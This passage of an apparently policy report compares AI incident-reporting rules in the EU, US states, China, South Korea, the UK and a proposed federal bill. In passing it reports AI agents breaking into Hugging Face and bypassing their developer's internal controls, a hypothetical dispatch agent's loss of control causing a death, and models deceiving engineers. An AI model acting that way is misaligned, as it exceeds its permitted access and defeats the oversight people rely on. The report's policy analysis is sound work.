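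Some states guard assessments of internal use more closely than incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because these assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security, such as an unexpected advance in automated research or deceptive behaviour that fell short of a reportable incident. States often lack the expertise and authority to act on such findings, and a finding is of little use if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Their argument is strong for sharing the assessments with federal agencies that can keep them confidential, but weaker for wider circulation, since a company that expects many readers will write a blander assessment.

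In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other intellectual property, as well as national security and the conduct of investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need. Article 55, which contains the reporting duty for models with systemic risk, applies the same protections to any information the AI Office receives under it.

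The confidentiality rules in Article 78 expressly preserve the authorities' power to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders within the EU. An extra restriction applies to some systems used by police, border or asylum authorities. If disclosure would endanger public or national security, an authority that received the information in confidence must first consult the authority that supplied it and the organisation using the system.

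Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements with them. Arnold and Llerena think the United States could benefit this way from the AI Office's reports, which are likely to be fuller than anything US states collect. This would first require such an arrangement, and it is unclear whether a US state office would count as another country's regulator.

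The EU does not exempt incident reports from public disclosure outright, as California does. Anyone can request them under the EU's general law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation. A company can therefore be fairly confident, but not certain, that its report will stay private.

### Counting the reports on one death

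Suppose the patient in the earlier example, whose death on 1 March was partly caused by an ambulance agent's error, was in France. The developer supplies the dispatch system in the EU and the US, and began to suspect its agent on 10 March. The earlier assumptions still apply, including that the agent's behaviour counts as a loss of control and that every rule is in force. The US state laws appear to apply to the developer and its model regardless of where someone dies, so a cautious company would report in all three states.

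| Latest date | Recipient | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | An appropriate police or public safety agency, if further deaths are imminent | State laws |
| 13 March | New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| 13 March | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | SB 315 |
| 20 March | The French market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 73 |
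| 20 March | The European AI Office | Code of Practice |
| 25 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

This makes six reports, or seven if the two Illinois offices need separate copies. The first could become several reports, because the agent may still be dispatching ambulances in a dozen cities, each with its own emergency services. This count excludes the Code's updates and final report.

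Others must also report the death. A French ambulance service that identifies the incident must tell the developer and the market surveillance authority, and that authority must notify the Commission. The Commission could therefore receive reports of the same death from both the developer and the French authority. If the agent had also exposed patient records, EU data-protection law would require a separate notice within 72 hours, normally from the ambulance service. The US federal agencies would welcome a voluntary notice, and the White House would presumably expect one.

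Writing the reports is a small burden for a company that trains frontier models, especially as the state forms require so little. The recipients' differing requirements cause more difficulty. For the states, the developer has to concede that it lost control of its model, which the EU reports don't require. Lawyers will want all the versions to agree, and reconciling them takes time during the days when the facts are least certain.

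The reports may overlap too little for the authorities' needs. California could have one paragraph about the death while the AI Office has a root-cause analysis, and neither law provides for combining the two.

### One report for several authorities

To avoid duplicate reports, California's law allows Cal OES to designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard fulfills California's reporting duty by meeting that standard, and violates California law if it fails to do so. New York's regulator has a similar power.

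Including guidance documents is unusual because it lets California make a voluntary federal document binding on companies that chose this route. But the October guidance probably doesn't qualify, because it leaves out stolen weights and help with weapons, both of which the state law can cover. Cal OES has little to designate because there is no federal reporting statute and Michael's process is unfinished.

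If California used this power, Cal OES could also stop receiving reports directly, because the federal standard need not require any report to the state. It would then depend on the federal government to share them. A state would be wise to secure access to the reports before designating a federal channel.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which companies could file incident reports required by several EU laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it and route each report to the right authorities. The AI amendment that took effect in July 2026 did not create the entry point, which was proposed in a separate bill. It still seems to be only a proposal, and under the Commission's text, companies would not have to use it until about 18 months after adoption.

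As the Commission drafted it, the entry point would cover reports under NIS2, data-protection law and the rules on banks' digital resilience, among others, but not serious incidents under the AI Act. In the French case, it could simplify the notices about leaked patient records, but the developer would still have to report the death separately to the French authority and the AI Office. Legislators could add the AI Act later, which would give the developer a single place to report in the EU, but it would still have to satisfy two definitions of the event and, in some cases, two deadlines.

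## China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and agreements between states

Few governments outside the EU and the United States require AI developers to report incidents. China's deadlines are much shorter than any described so far, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents, so an AI failure counts only if it damages a network, a computer system or data.

### China's rules on cybersecurity incidents

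The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one. The deadlines below follow China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

| Who must report | Deadline | First recipient |
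|---|---|---|
| Operators whose incident affects critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The cybersecurity agency and the police |
| Bodies under central government departments | 2 hours | Their department's cyberspace office |
| All other operators | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace agency |

The clock starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The operator must grade the incident before the deadline, because the duty covers only the three most serious of four grades. If a very serious incident affects critical infrastructure, the agency that receives the report must inform the national regulator and the national police within half an hour.

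An incident's grade depends on its consequences. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists thresholds for what appears to be the most serious grade. They include effects on more than half of a province's population, disruption of transport or utilities for over 10 million people, a leak of 100 million people's personal information, and direct losses above 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million). Illegal or harmful material on the home page of a central news website also qualifies if it stays up for six hours or people repost it 100,000 times.

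Because an operator may be unable to explain a complicated failure within an hour, the first notice can be limited to the organisation, the systems affected, what happened and when, the impact, and the measures taken so far. The operator then has 24 hours to add a preliminary analysis of the causes, the likely course of the incident and any leads for investigators. A full report on causes, damage, liability and lessons is due within 30 days of resolving the incident, compared with 60 under the EU Code.

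### How far the Chinese rules reach AI failures

DLA Piper's *China New Stricter and 4-Hour Data Breach Reporting Requirements for Certain Incidents* (2025) explains that human factors, defects in software or hardware, and natural disasters, as well as attacks, can cause an incident. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records by mistake, the hospital might have to report it.

But the incident must harm networks, information systems or data and also have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. If the ambulance agent from the earlier example crashed the dispatch system for a whole Chinese province, the operator might have one hour to report. A patient's death would not be a cybersecurity incident if the agent sent the ambulance to the wrong address while every computer ran normally. Fatal advice from a chatbot and biased refusals of benefits would fall outside the rules for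 the same reason. So would most near misses, since the definition requires harm.

Theft of model weights is harder to classify. Weights are data, so the theft could qualify, but the developer would first have to decide whether it reached a reportable grade. The company's direct loss is unclear when thieves copy the weights and leave the original file in place.

The duty also seems to fall on whoever runs the damaged network, who may know very little about the model. Operators must require by contract that the firms maintaining their systems or security tell them about incidents and help with the report. This requirement would cover an AI supplier that maintains a customer's system, but probably not one that only sells access to a model.

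China does not clearly have a general duty to report AI incidents. Its legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the article states principles and places no direct duty on companies, according to JETRO's *Key Points of the Amended Cybersecurity Law and the Incident Reporting Measures* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. The 2023 measures on generative AI services come closer, because they require providers that find illegal content or illegal use of their service to act and report to the authorities. This may be why Wei and Heim counted China among the places with a mandate in 2025, but a duty to report illegal content is very different from a duty to report that a model escaped its developer's control. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) mentions newer Chinese rules on human-like AI services and on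 agents but does not identify an incident-reporting duty in either.

### South Korea's draft deadline

South Korea has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect with its decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, for which the government set a threshold of 10^26 training operations (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), the same as in the US state laws. The system must also use cutting-edge technology and be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

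Companies responsible for such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting a serious incident. The government left the reporting channel to a ministerial notice.

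In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of the notice that would require a report within seven days of a serious incident. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists the other deadlines: an initial submission three months after the ministry confirms a system is covered, another within a month of a material change or a new risk, and one every year after that. The draft package also calls for initial and follow-up reports on incidents.

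Almost a year later the notice was still a draft. On 24 August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to delay it until work on revising the Act was finished (BSA's *Opinion on the Draft Notice on Implementing AI Safety Obligations* (2026)). As of late August, a developer whose model caused a disaster in South Korea had to respond to the incident but had no fixed deadline for reporting it. Not reporting was still risky, because the minister can inspect a company and order it to suspend or correct a system.

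The seven-day limit would fall between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days if the ministry adopts it. For now it would bind only foreign companies, since Schwab and colleagues classify South Korea as having no local developer that had trained a model above 10^26 operations by the end of July. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local agent whom the ministry can contact.

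South Korean banks and other financial companies have separate guidelines, issued in 2026. These call for an immediate report to the financial supervisor when an AI incident that could become a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". The words "may occur" cover near misses, which hardly any other rule does. The guidelines are voluntary and set no penalties.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan has a law that promotes AI but no binding duty to report AI incidents. Its voluntary guidance, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), incorporates principles for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. Schwab and colleagues found two reporting provisions in Japan, both concerning the government's own use of generative AI, one for public bodies and one for their suppliers.

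These provisions may be stronger in practice than their wording suggests. A Japanese expert told the research team that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", because compliance affects who wins contracts. This claim comes from a single interview, and the pressure to comply would matter most for a developer that sells to the government. Neither provision would cover an incident inside the laboratory of a developer with no government contracts.

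Schwab and colleagues recorded 44 British AI policy provisions across the four areas they studied, but only two covered reporting serious incidents, and the one aimed at developers is a non-binding template for evaluations. The UK has focused on testing models. Its AI Security Institute examines only the frontier systems that companies choose to submit, and it has no statutory mandate or power to make a developer change anything. The institute voluntarily published the incidents from its own July tests. No AI law would require a developer to tell the institute about similar incidents inside its own offices, though data-protection law would still apply if personal information leaked.

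In September 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

South Korea, Japan and the UK are fairly typical. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and the EU, choosing places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer. Five researchers searched the original texts of laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills, using AI tools for much of the extraction, and found 101 relevant documents. An outside expert then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

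This team recorded both reporting duties and "confirmed absences", cases where it completed a predefined search and found no duty. Most trackers of AI policy list only existing rules, so a country that nobody has examined looks the same as one with no rule. A provision counted as a reporting duty only if it concerned harm roughly as severe as what the EU defines as a "serious incident".

The team found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 confirmed absences. It seems to have counted absences by document, since there were only twenty jurisdictions. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how seldom AI policy documents deal with reporting than of how many countries lack a reporting duty.

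Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no duty at all, and France and Germany have one only because EU law applies there.

Most of the 27 provisions are weak. Nine are aimed at AI providers, and only three of those, all in EU law, are binding and in force. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Only six set a definite reporting deadline, including six hours in two sets of Indian cybersecurity guidelines and 72 hours in a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Brazil's general AI bill would add duties for providers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years.

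Eight of the provisions send AI incidents through existing channels for reporting other events, such as cyberattacks, financial crime or leaked health data. This approach is quick, and the regulator already has power over the companies concerned. But these channels usually keep their original reporting triggers, so an AI failure that leaks no data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money may not have to be reported to anyone. China, which the survey excludes, has the same problem. India and Israel have adapted the triggers without building new systems. India's cyber-response agency lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events covered by its six-hour rule, and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes.

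The survey examined what documents require and did not check whether anyone files reports. It also left out national security, where some of the most important arrangements may be secret. Because it counted only duties that cover actual harm, it would have missed a duty that covered only near misses.

### Ratings for 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, takes a different approach and gives some credit for practice. It rates 24 countries, including the United States and China, on 22 indicators as of 31 August 2026. One of these covers incident reporting and the sharing of near misses. Researchers answered six yes-or-no questions for each country and assigned one of five tiers:

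- S: an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, a formal way to pass information on, and published records of real incidents that officials have received or handled since 2024. The country must also cover near misses or have responded officially to incidents listed in public databases.
- A: a channel, a legal duty and published records of handling.
- B: at least one of a channel, a duty or a formal way to pass information on. Records of handling combined with official responses also suffice.
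- C: records of handling or official responses only.
- D: none of these.

Only around a quarter of the countries, or about six, reached tier S or A for incident reporting, which was among the weakest of the 22 indicators. About two-thirds reached those tiers for setting standards.

Even tier A requires no deadline, no penalty and no coverage of near misses, and a duty confined to one sector could apparently satisfy it. France, Germany and Italy are credited with EU law, which is one reason the results don't fully match those of Schwab and colleagues. General cybersecurity rules count only if they mention AI, so China's one-hour deadline would not count by itself. The researchers also recorded a "no" wherever they found no public evidence, which may understate what secretive governments do.

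### Channels between governments

A model trained in one country can cause damage in another within minutes, and the first authority to learn of it may have no power to stop it. According to the World Internet Conference, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for warning other countries about AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

The existing channels were mostly built to handle cyberattacks. National computer emergency teams belong to networks such as FIRST, which is worldwide, and APCERT, which covers the Asia-Pacific. These teams could pass on a warning about an agent that was breaking into companies, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but they are not an obvious place to report a chatbot's fatal advice. National AI safety institutes also have a network, but they mainly use it to test models together.

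The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has tried to make reports from different countries comparable. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which governments can adapt to their own laws. It does not require anyone to report, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports. The European Commission says its draft guidance on serious incidents is meant to align with the framework. A shared form would make the reports to the AI Office and California in the French ambulance case easier to compare, but it would not settle which incidents qualify for reporting.

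The OECD also runs an AI incident monitor. It collects and sorts media stories automatically, so it covers only incidents that journalists have already reported. A rise in its figures may partly reflect more press coverage.

Two more ambitious arrangements have not yet taken effect. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. It is not yet clear who would disclose what, or whether the disclosures would go to governments or the public. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes both the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. But Britain will be asking other countries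 to agree to disclosure that its own law does not require.

The other is a channel for AI incidents between the United States and China. The US government announced it, along with a regular dialogue on AI, after a summit in September 2026 (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two governments apparently still have to settle which incidents would justify a call, who would answer, and how much either side would reveal about its most advanced models.

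Governments can also share only the incidents they know about. The US federal government depends on voluntary notices from companies and on state offices that don't have to forward the reports they receive. The Chinese government can expect to learn of a major power grid failure within hours, but its cybersecurity rules would not require a Chinese developer to report a model that deceived its engineers without causing damage.

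## Why the deadlines and thresholds differ

China's one-hour deadline comes from cybersecurity rules that were not written for AI. The EU and the American states wrote new rules for AI, but most of their deadlines also appear in older laws on other subjects. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident in New York, 15 days in California and between two and 15 days in the EU. There are four plausible reasons for these differences. Governments may have copied different older laws, wanted reports for different purposes, bargained with different opponents or reacted to different events. Copying seems to explain most of the deadlines and bargaining most of the thresholds, while events have so far changed bills more than enacted laws.

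### The medical-device clock

Article 87 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. Its deadlines match those in Article 73 of the AI Act.

| Deadline | Medical devices, Article 87 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious threat to public health | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
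| 10 days | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
| 15 days | Any other serious incident | Any other serious incident |

The two articles are also worded similarly. Both start the outer limit when the company becomes aware of the incident, require a report of a death as soon as the company suspects a causal link, and allow an incomplete first report. The resemblance also explains why the AI Act sets a shorter deadline for a ruined power substation than for a death. For devices, the two-day limit covers dangers that may spread to many patients. The AI Act applies the same limit to infrastructure failures and widespread infringements, presumably because they too can affect many people at once.

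The drafting history suggests borrowing but doesn't confirm it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had a single limit of 15 days. In 2023 the European Parliament asked for 72 hours, which would have matched New York's limit. The final text instead has all three device deadlines, but its recitals do not name Article 87 as their source. Still, it is very unlikely that the negotiators arrived at the same three numbers, in the same order of urgency, without looking at Article 87. It would also have been a natural place to look. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) argues that the AI Act, despite its reputation as a law about rights, follows a template familiar to product-safety lawyers.

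EU medical device rules count an incident as serious if it "might have led" to death or serious harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same words, but the final Act dropped them, so its definition requires harm and no longer covers near misses.

A definition written for products also fits general-purpose models poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the whole duty on frontier models depends on how one interprets "serious incident". It says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why. LawAI would interpret the definition in light of the duty's purpose, which is to keep regulators informed.

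Not every EU deadline comes from an earlier law. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a limit found in neither Article 87 nor NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The five-day limit may simply be a number picked from between two and ten.

### Where 72 hours comes from

Since 2018, the EU's general data-protection law has required companies to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure sets the same deadline. In AI legislation, the 72-hour deadline first appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes the parallel with these earlier deadlines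 but does not say that the bill's drafters copied them.

The wording also suggests that the AI rules borrowed from cyber rules. Under the 2022 cyber law, the 72 hours run from when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. Under SB 1047, the clock started when a developer learned facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief, a phrase the New York and Illinois laws later adopted. New York's alternative starting point, a "determination" that an incident has occurred, may come from the state's own cyber rules for banks, which must report to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of "determining" that an incident has happened.

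The older reporting rules for medical devices and data breaches each suit some AI incidents and not others. Harm from a device usually comes to light through hospitals, one patient at a time, and the manufacturer needs time to work out whether its product was responsible. Fatal advice from a chatbot is similar. A data breach can get much worse overnight, and so can an incident involving an uncontrolled AI agent on the internet. The EU and New York mostly based their deadlines on the slower and faster kinds of harm respectively, though each rule has to cover both kinds.

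### Purpose explains less than it should

Legislators do not appear to have chosen deadlines to suit the reports' purpose, because emergency authorities would then have the shortest ones. California gives developers 15 days to report to an emergency office, while New York gives them 72 hours to report to a financial regulator. Illinois combines an emergency agency with a short deadline, but it also sends reports to the attorney general.

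The 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which all three states share, reflects purpose more clearly. It requires notice to someone who can intervene, instead of the usual recipient. The EU's tiers also partly reflect purpose, since the device rules they resemble set deadlines by the severity of the incident. But severity is only a rough guide to urgency. An authority can do more about a stolen model that nobody has yet misused than about a death last week, and the Code gives developers five days to report the theft.

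### What California and New York gave up

The state laws changed a great deal between their first versions and their last.

| Text | Ordinary deadline | Scale of harm that counts as catastrophic | Is theft of weights reportable before anyone is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 72 hours | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, among others | Yes, if it demonstrably raised the risk of such harm |
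| New York RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | 72 hours | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Yes, if it demonstrably raised the risk of such harm |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | 15 days | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | 72 hours | As in SB 53 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | 72 hours | As in SB 53 | No |

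The triggers in the last column affect reporting much more than the drop in the casualty figure from 100 to 50, since a disaster of either size would be public anyway. Under SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, a developer would have had to report several kinds of failure, including stolen weights and a model acting on its own, once they demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 kept a similar risk test only for deception, and requires developers to report stolen weights and loss of control only after a death or injury. This probably explains why Senator Scott Wiener thinks SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

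The reporting rules were a small part of the fight over SB 1047. According to the Kiowa County Press, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and worried about innovation. The industry's complaint was similar. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and "not appropriately risk based". None of these objections is about how quickly a developer should report an incident.

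Even so, the new bill dropped the 72-hour deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the "strict 72-hour reporting window" among the most controversial provisions removed, along with a compulsory means of shutting a model down, safety requirements before training could begin, annual outside audits, and penalties of up to 30% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Lengthening the deadline was a minor concession compared with removing the others. It is unclear who asked for 15 days. The EU's longest limit is also 15 days, and some of the same experts worked on both the California and EU rules, but CSIS gives no evidence that anyone copied the figure from one to the other.

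After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), adopted the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. It gave the legislature a respectable basis for a law built on disclosure, which companies disliked much less than liability. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what large developers already claimed to do. Supporters can reasonably answer that making a promise a legal duty has value, since a company can drop a promise whenever it likes. Critics saw a retreat, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes a law weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

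While SB 53 was still under discussion, New York's legislature passed a harsher bill, the RAISE Act. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment replaced most of the text with California's, including the definition of a reportable incident, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California, in *The new frontier*.

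New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which Hochul highlighted in her signing statement. Both sides could easily accept it because the governor could say that New York's law was tougher than California's, while developers only had to write a few lines sooner, and almost no incidents would meet the new definition. The state had in effect given up a broad definition of reportable incidents in return for faster reports, which was a poor exchange if it wanted early warning.

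### What Illinois copied

Illinois took California's definition and New York's deadline, but without the deadline's alternative starting point. It added a yearly independent audit, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. CSIS's analysis stops in June 2026, before the governor signed the bill, so it may describe an earlier version.

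Dunne thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, and CSIS confirms that legislators in different states worked together. If so, the remaining difference in deadlines comes from the order in which the states acted and is little evidence that they disagreed about how fast a report should be. California had settled on 15 days before New York had finished bargaining, and Illinois could choose between the two states' deadlines.

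All three laws were also complete before OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that breach cannot explain any of their provisions.

### OpenAI's request after the breach

On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

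The monitoring duty is the best part of the proposal, because the state laws do not require developers to look for incidents.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is much narrower. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This matches the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, and the word "could" means the definition would also cover some failed attempts. But it would miss the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model didn't bypass anyone's security in either case. It would probably also miss the earlier warning signs at OpenAI, when the agents were bypassing only the company's own controls. A definition based on one incident is likely to cover only similar incidents.

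No amendment seems to have followed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left almost no time to pass one, and the next session does not begin until 7 December.

OpenAI's reasons for asking to be regulated were mixed. It had just suffered an embarrassment that its competitors might repeat, and a rule for everyone would share the burden. It had also published a plan for national rules in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the plan proposed a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. If OpenAI expected Congress to copy the states, it had good reason to care what the state laws required.

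### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four cosponsors. The bill uses the states' four categories of critical safety incident but would remove the requirement of death or injury from two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control. It leaves the deception category unchanged.

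A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, and 24 hours to tell the police if lives are in imminent danger. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require more detail than the states' short forms do. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

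The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable under this bill as a "loss of control", though neither the bill nor the state laws define that term.

The new bill's shorter deadline looks more like a copy of the states' rules than a response to the breach. An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, had allowed 15 days. The sponsors had been revising that draft for seven weeks before OpenAI's admission, and two of the three states had by then settled on 72 hours with the same reasonable-belief test. The new bill's text is time-stamped the morning after the admission, and the breach may have hastened the bill or helped it win support.

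The bill has not become law. It was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, and neither chamber seems to have voted on this one since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

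### One national rule, or several

In exchange for the federal duty, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws, so a state could presumably require a hospital, but not the company that built the model, to report an AI failure.

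This ban on state reporting requirements is broader than the federal duty that would replace them. It covers reports about "an AI model" of any size, while the federal duty applies only to developers using more than 10^26 training operations. It also covers the "material failure of a safety mitigation", which is not a federal trigger. States therefore could not require reports of near misses or reports from smaller developers, and the federal government would not collect them either. The Under Secretary could widen this gap by raising the computing threshold, but could not narrow it by lowering the threshold.

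The sponsors' main argument is that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a uniform national standard that avoids this. Uniformity would have particular benefits for incident reporting, since a federal office could see incidents from every developer and warn the whole country. But the state rules don't yet differ much. The three states share a definition, and a developer that reports to all of them within 72 hours meets every ordinary deadline. Dunne expects companies to follow the strictest common standard, as many did with European privacy law. The argument is stronger as a prediction, since a dozen more states could each write their own definition.

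Congress has already rejected the most extreme way to make the rules uniform, which was to block state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft included federal rules but would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act blocks fewer kinds of state law but does so indefinitely.

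Some people who want stronger safety rules are open to a national standard. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would accept a ban limited to the functions Congress has taken over, and only if the federal rules meet a set of minimum conditions. The FRONTIER Act does not tie the ban to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties but left the ban in place, developers might not have to report to anyone.

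The best argument for letting states differ is that Congress has been using their work. *A View from DC*, from IAPP, points out that the bill's definition comes from California, its deadline matches New York's, and the sponsors' June draft built on Illinois's audits. CSIS likewise describes the states as test beds for federal policy. The states have shown that such rules can pass a legislature, but not yet that they work. California and New York will soon apply different deadlines to the same definition, which would allow an unusually clean comparison if enough incidents met the definition.

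Some supporters of light regulation would rather avoid a statute for now. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the voluntary accord between the White House and the leading developers as a path to self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Other advocates of limited government accept compulsory disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. It identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of all three laws. On that view, a shared duty to disclose matters more than whether the deadline is three or 15 days.

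The outline of the SAFE AI Act proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would keep most of the benefits of a national office without the gap in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would lose the certainty of a single rule, but a state could add near misses to the list of reportable events after the next breach without waiting for Congress.

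## What authorities have done with reports so far

Legislators bargained hard over triggers and deadlines but wrote much less about what an authority should do with a report. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but hardly any duty to use them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send, but the law gives it few ways to act on it.

| Step | EU AI Office (frontier models) | California's Office of Emergency Services |
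|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Developers must report to it; it has no deadline for responding | Must run a channel for developers and the public |
| Triage | Left to the Office | Must review developers' reports and may review the public's; no criteria or deadline |
| Questions to the company | May demand documents and answers | No power of its own |
| Investigation | May test the model; need not commission an outside investigation | Not mentioned |
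| Corrective measures | The Commission may order changes or restrict the model | Not mentioned |
| Publication | Not required | Must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027 |

National authorities in the EU will have seven days to take appropriate measures on reports about high-risk systems. The AI Office has no such deadline for reports about frontier models, so it could read one and do nothing. If it does ask the developer questions, the Commission can fine the developer under Article 101 of the AI Act for an incomplete or misleading answer, as well as for the original failing.

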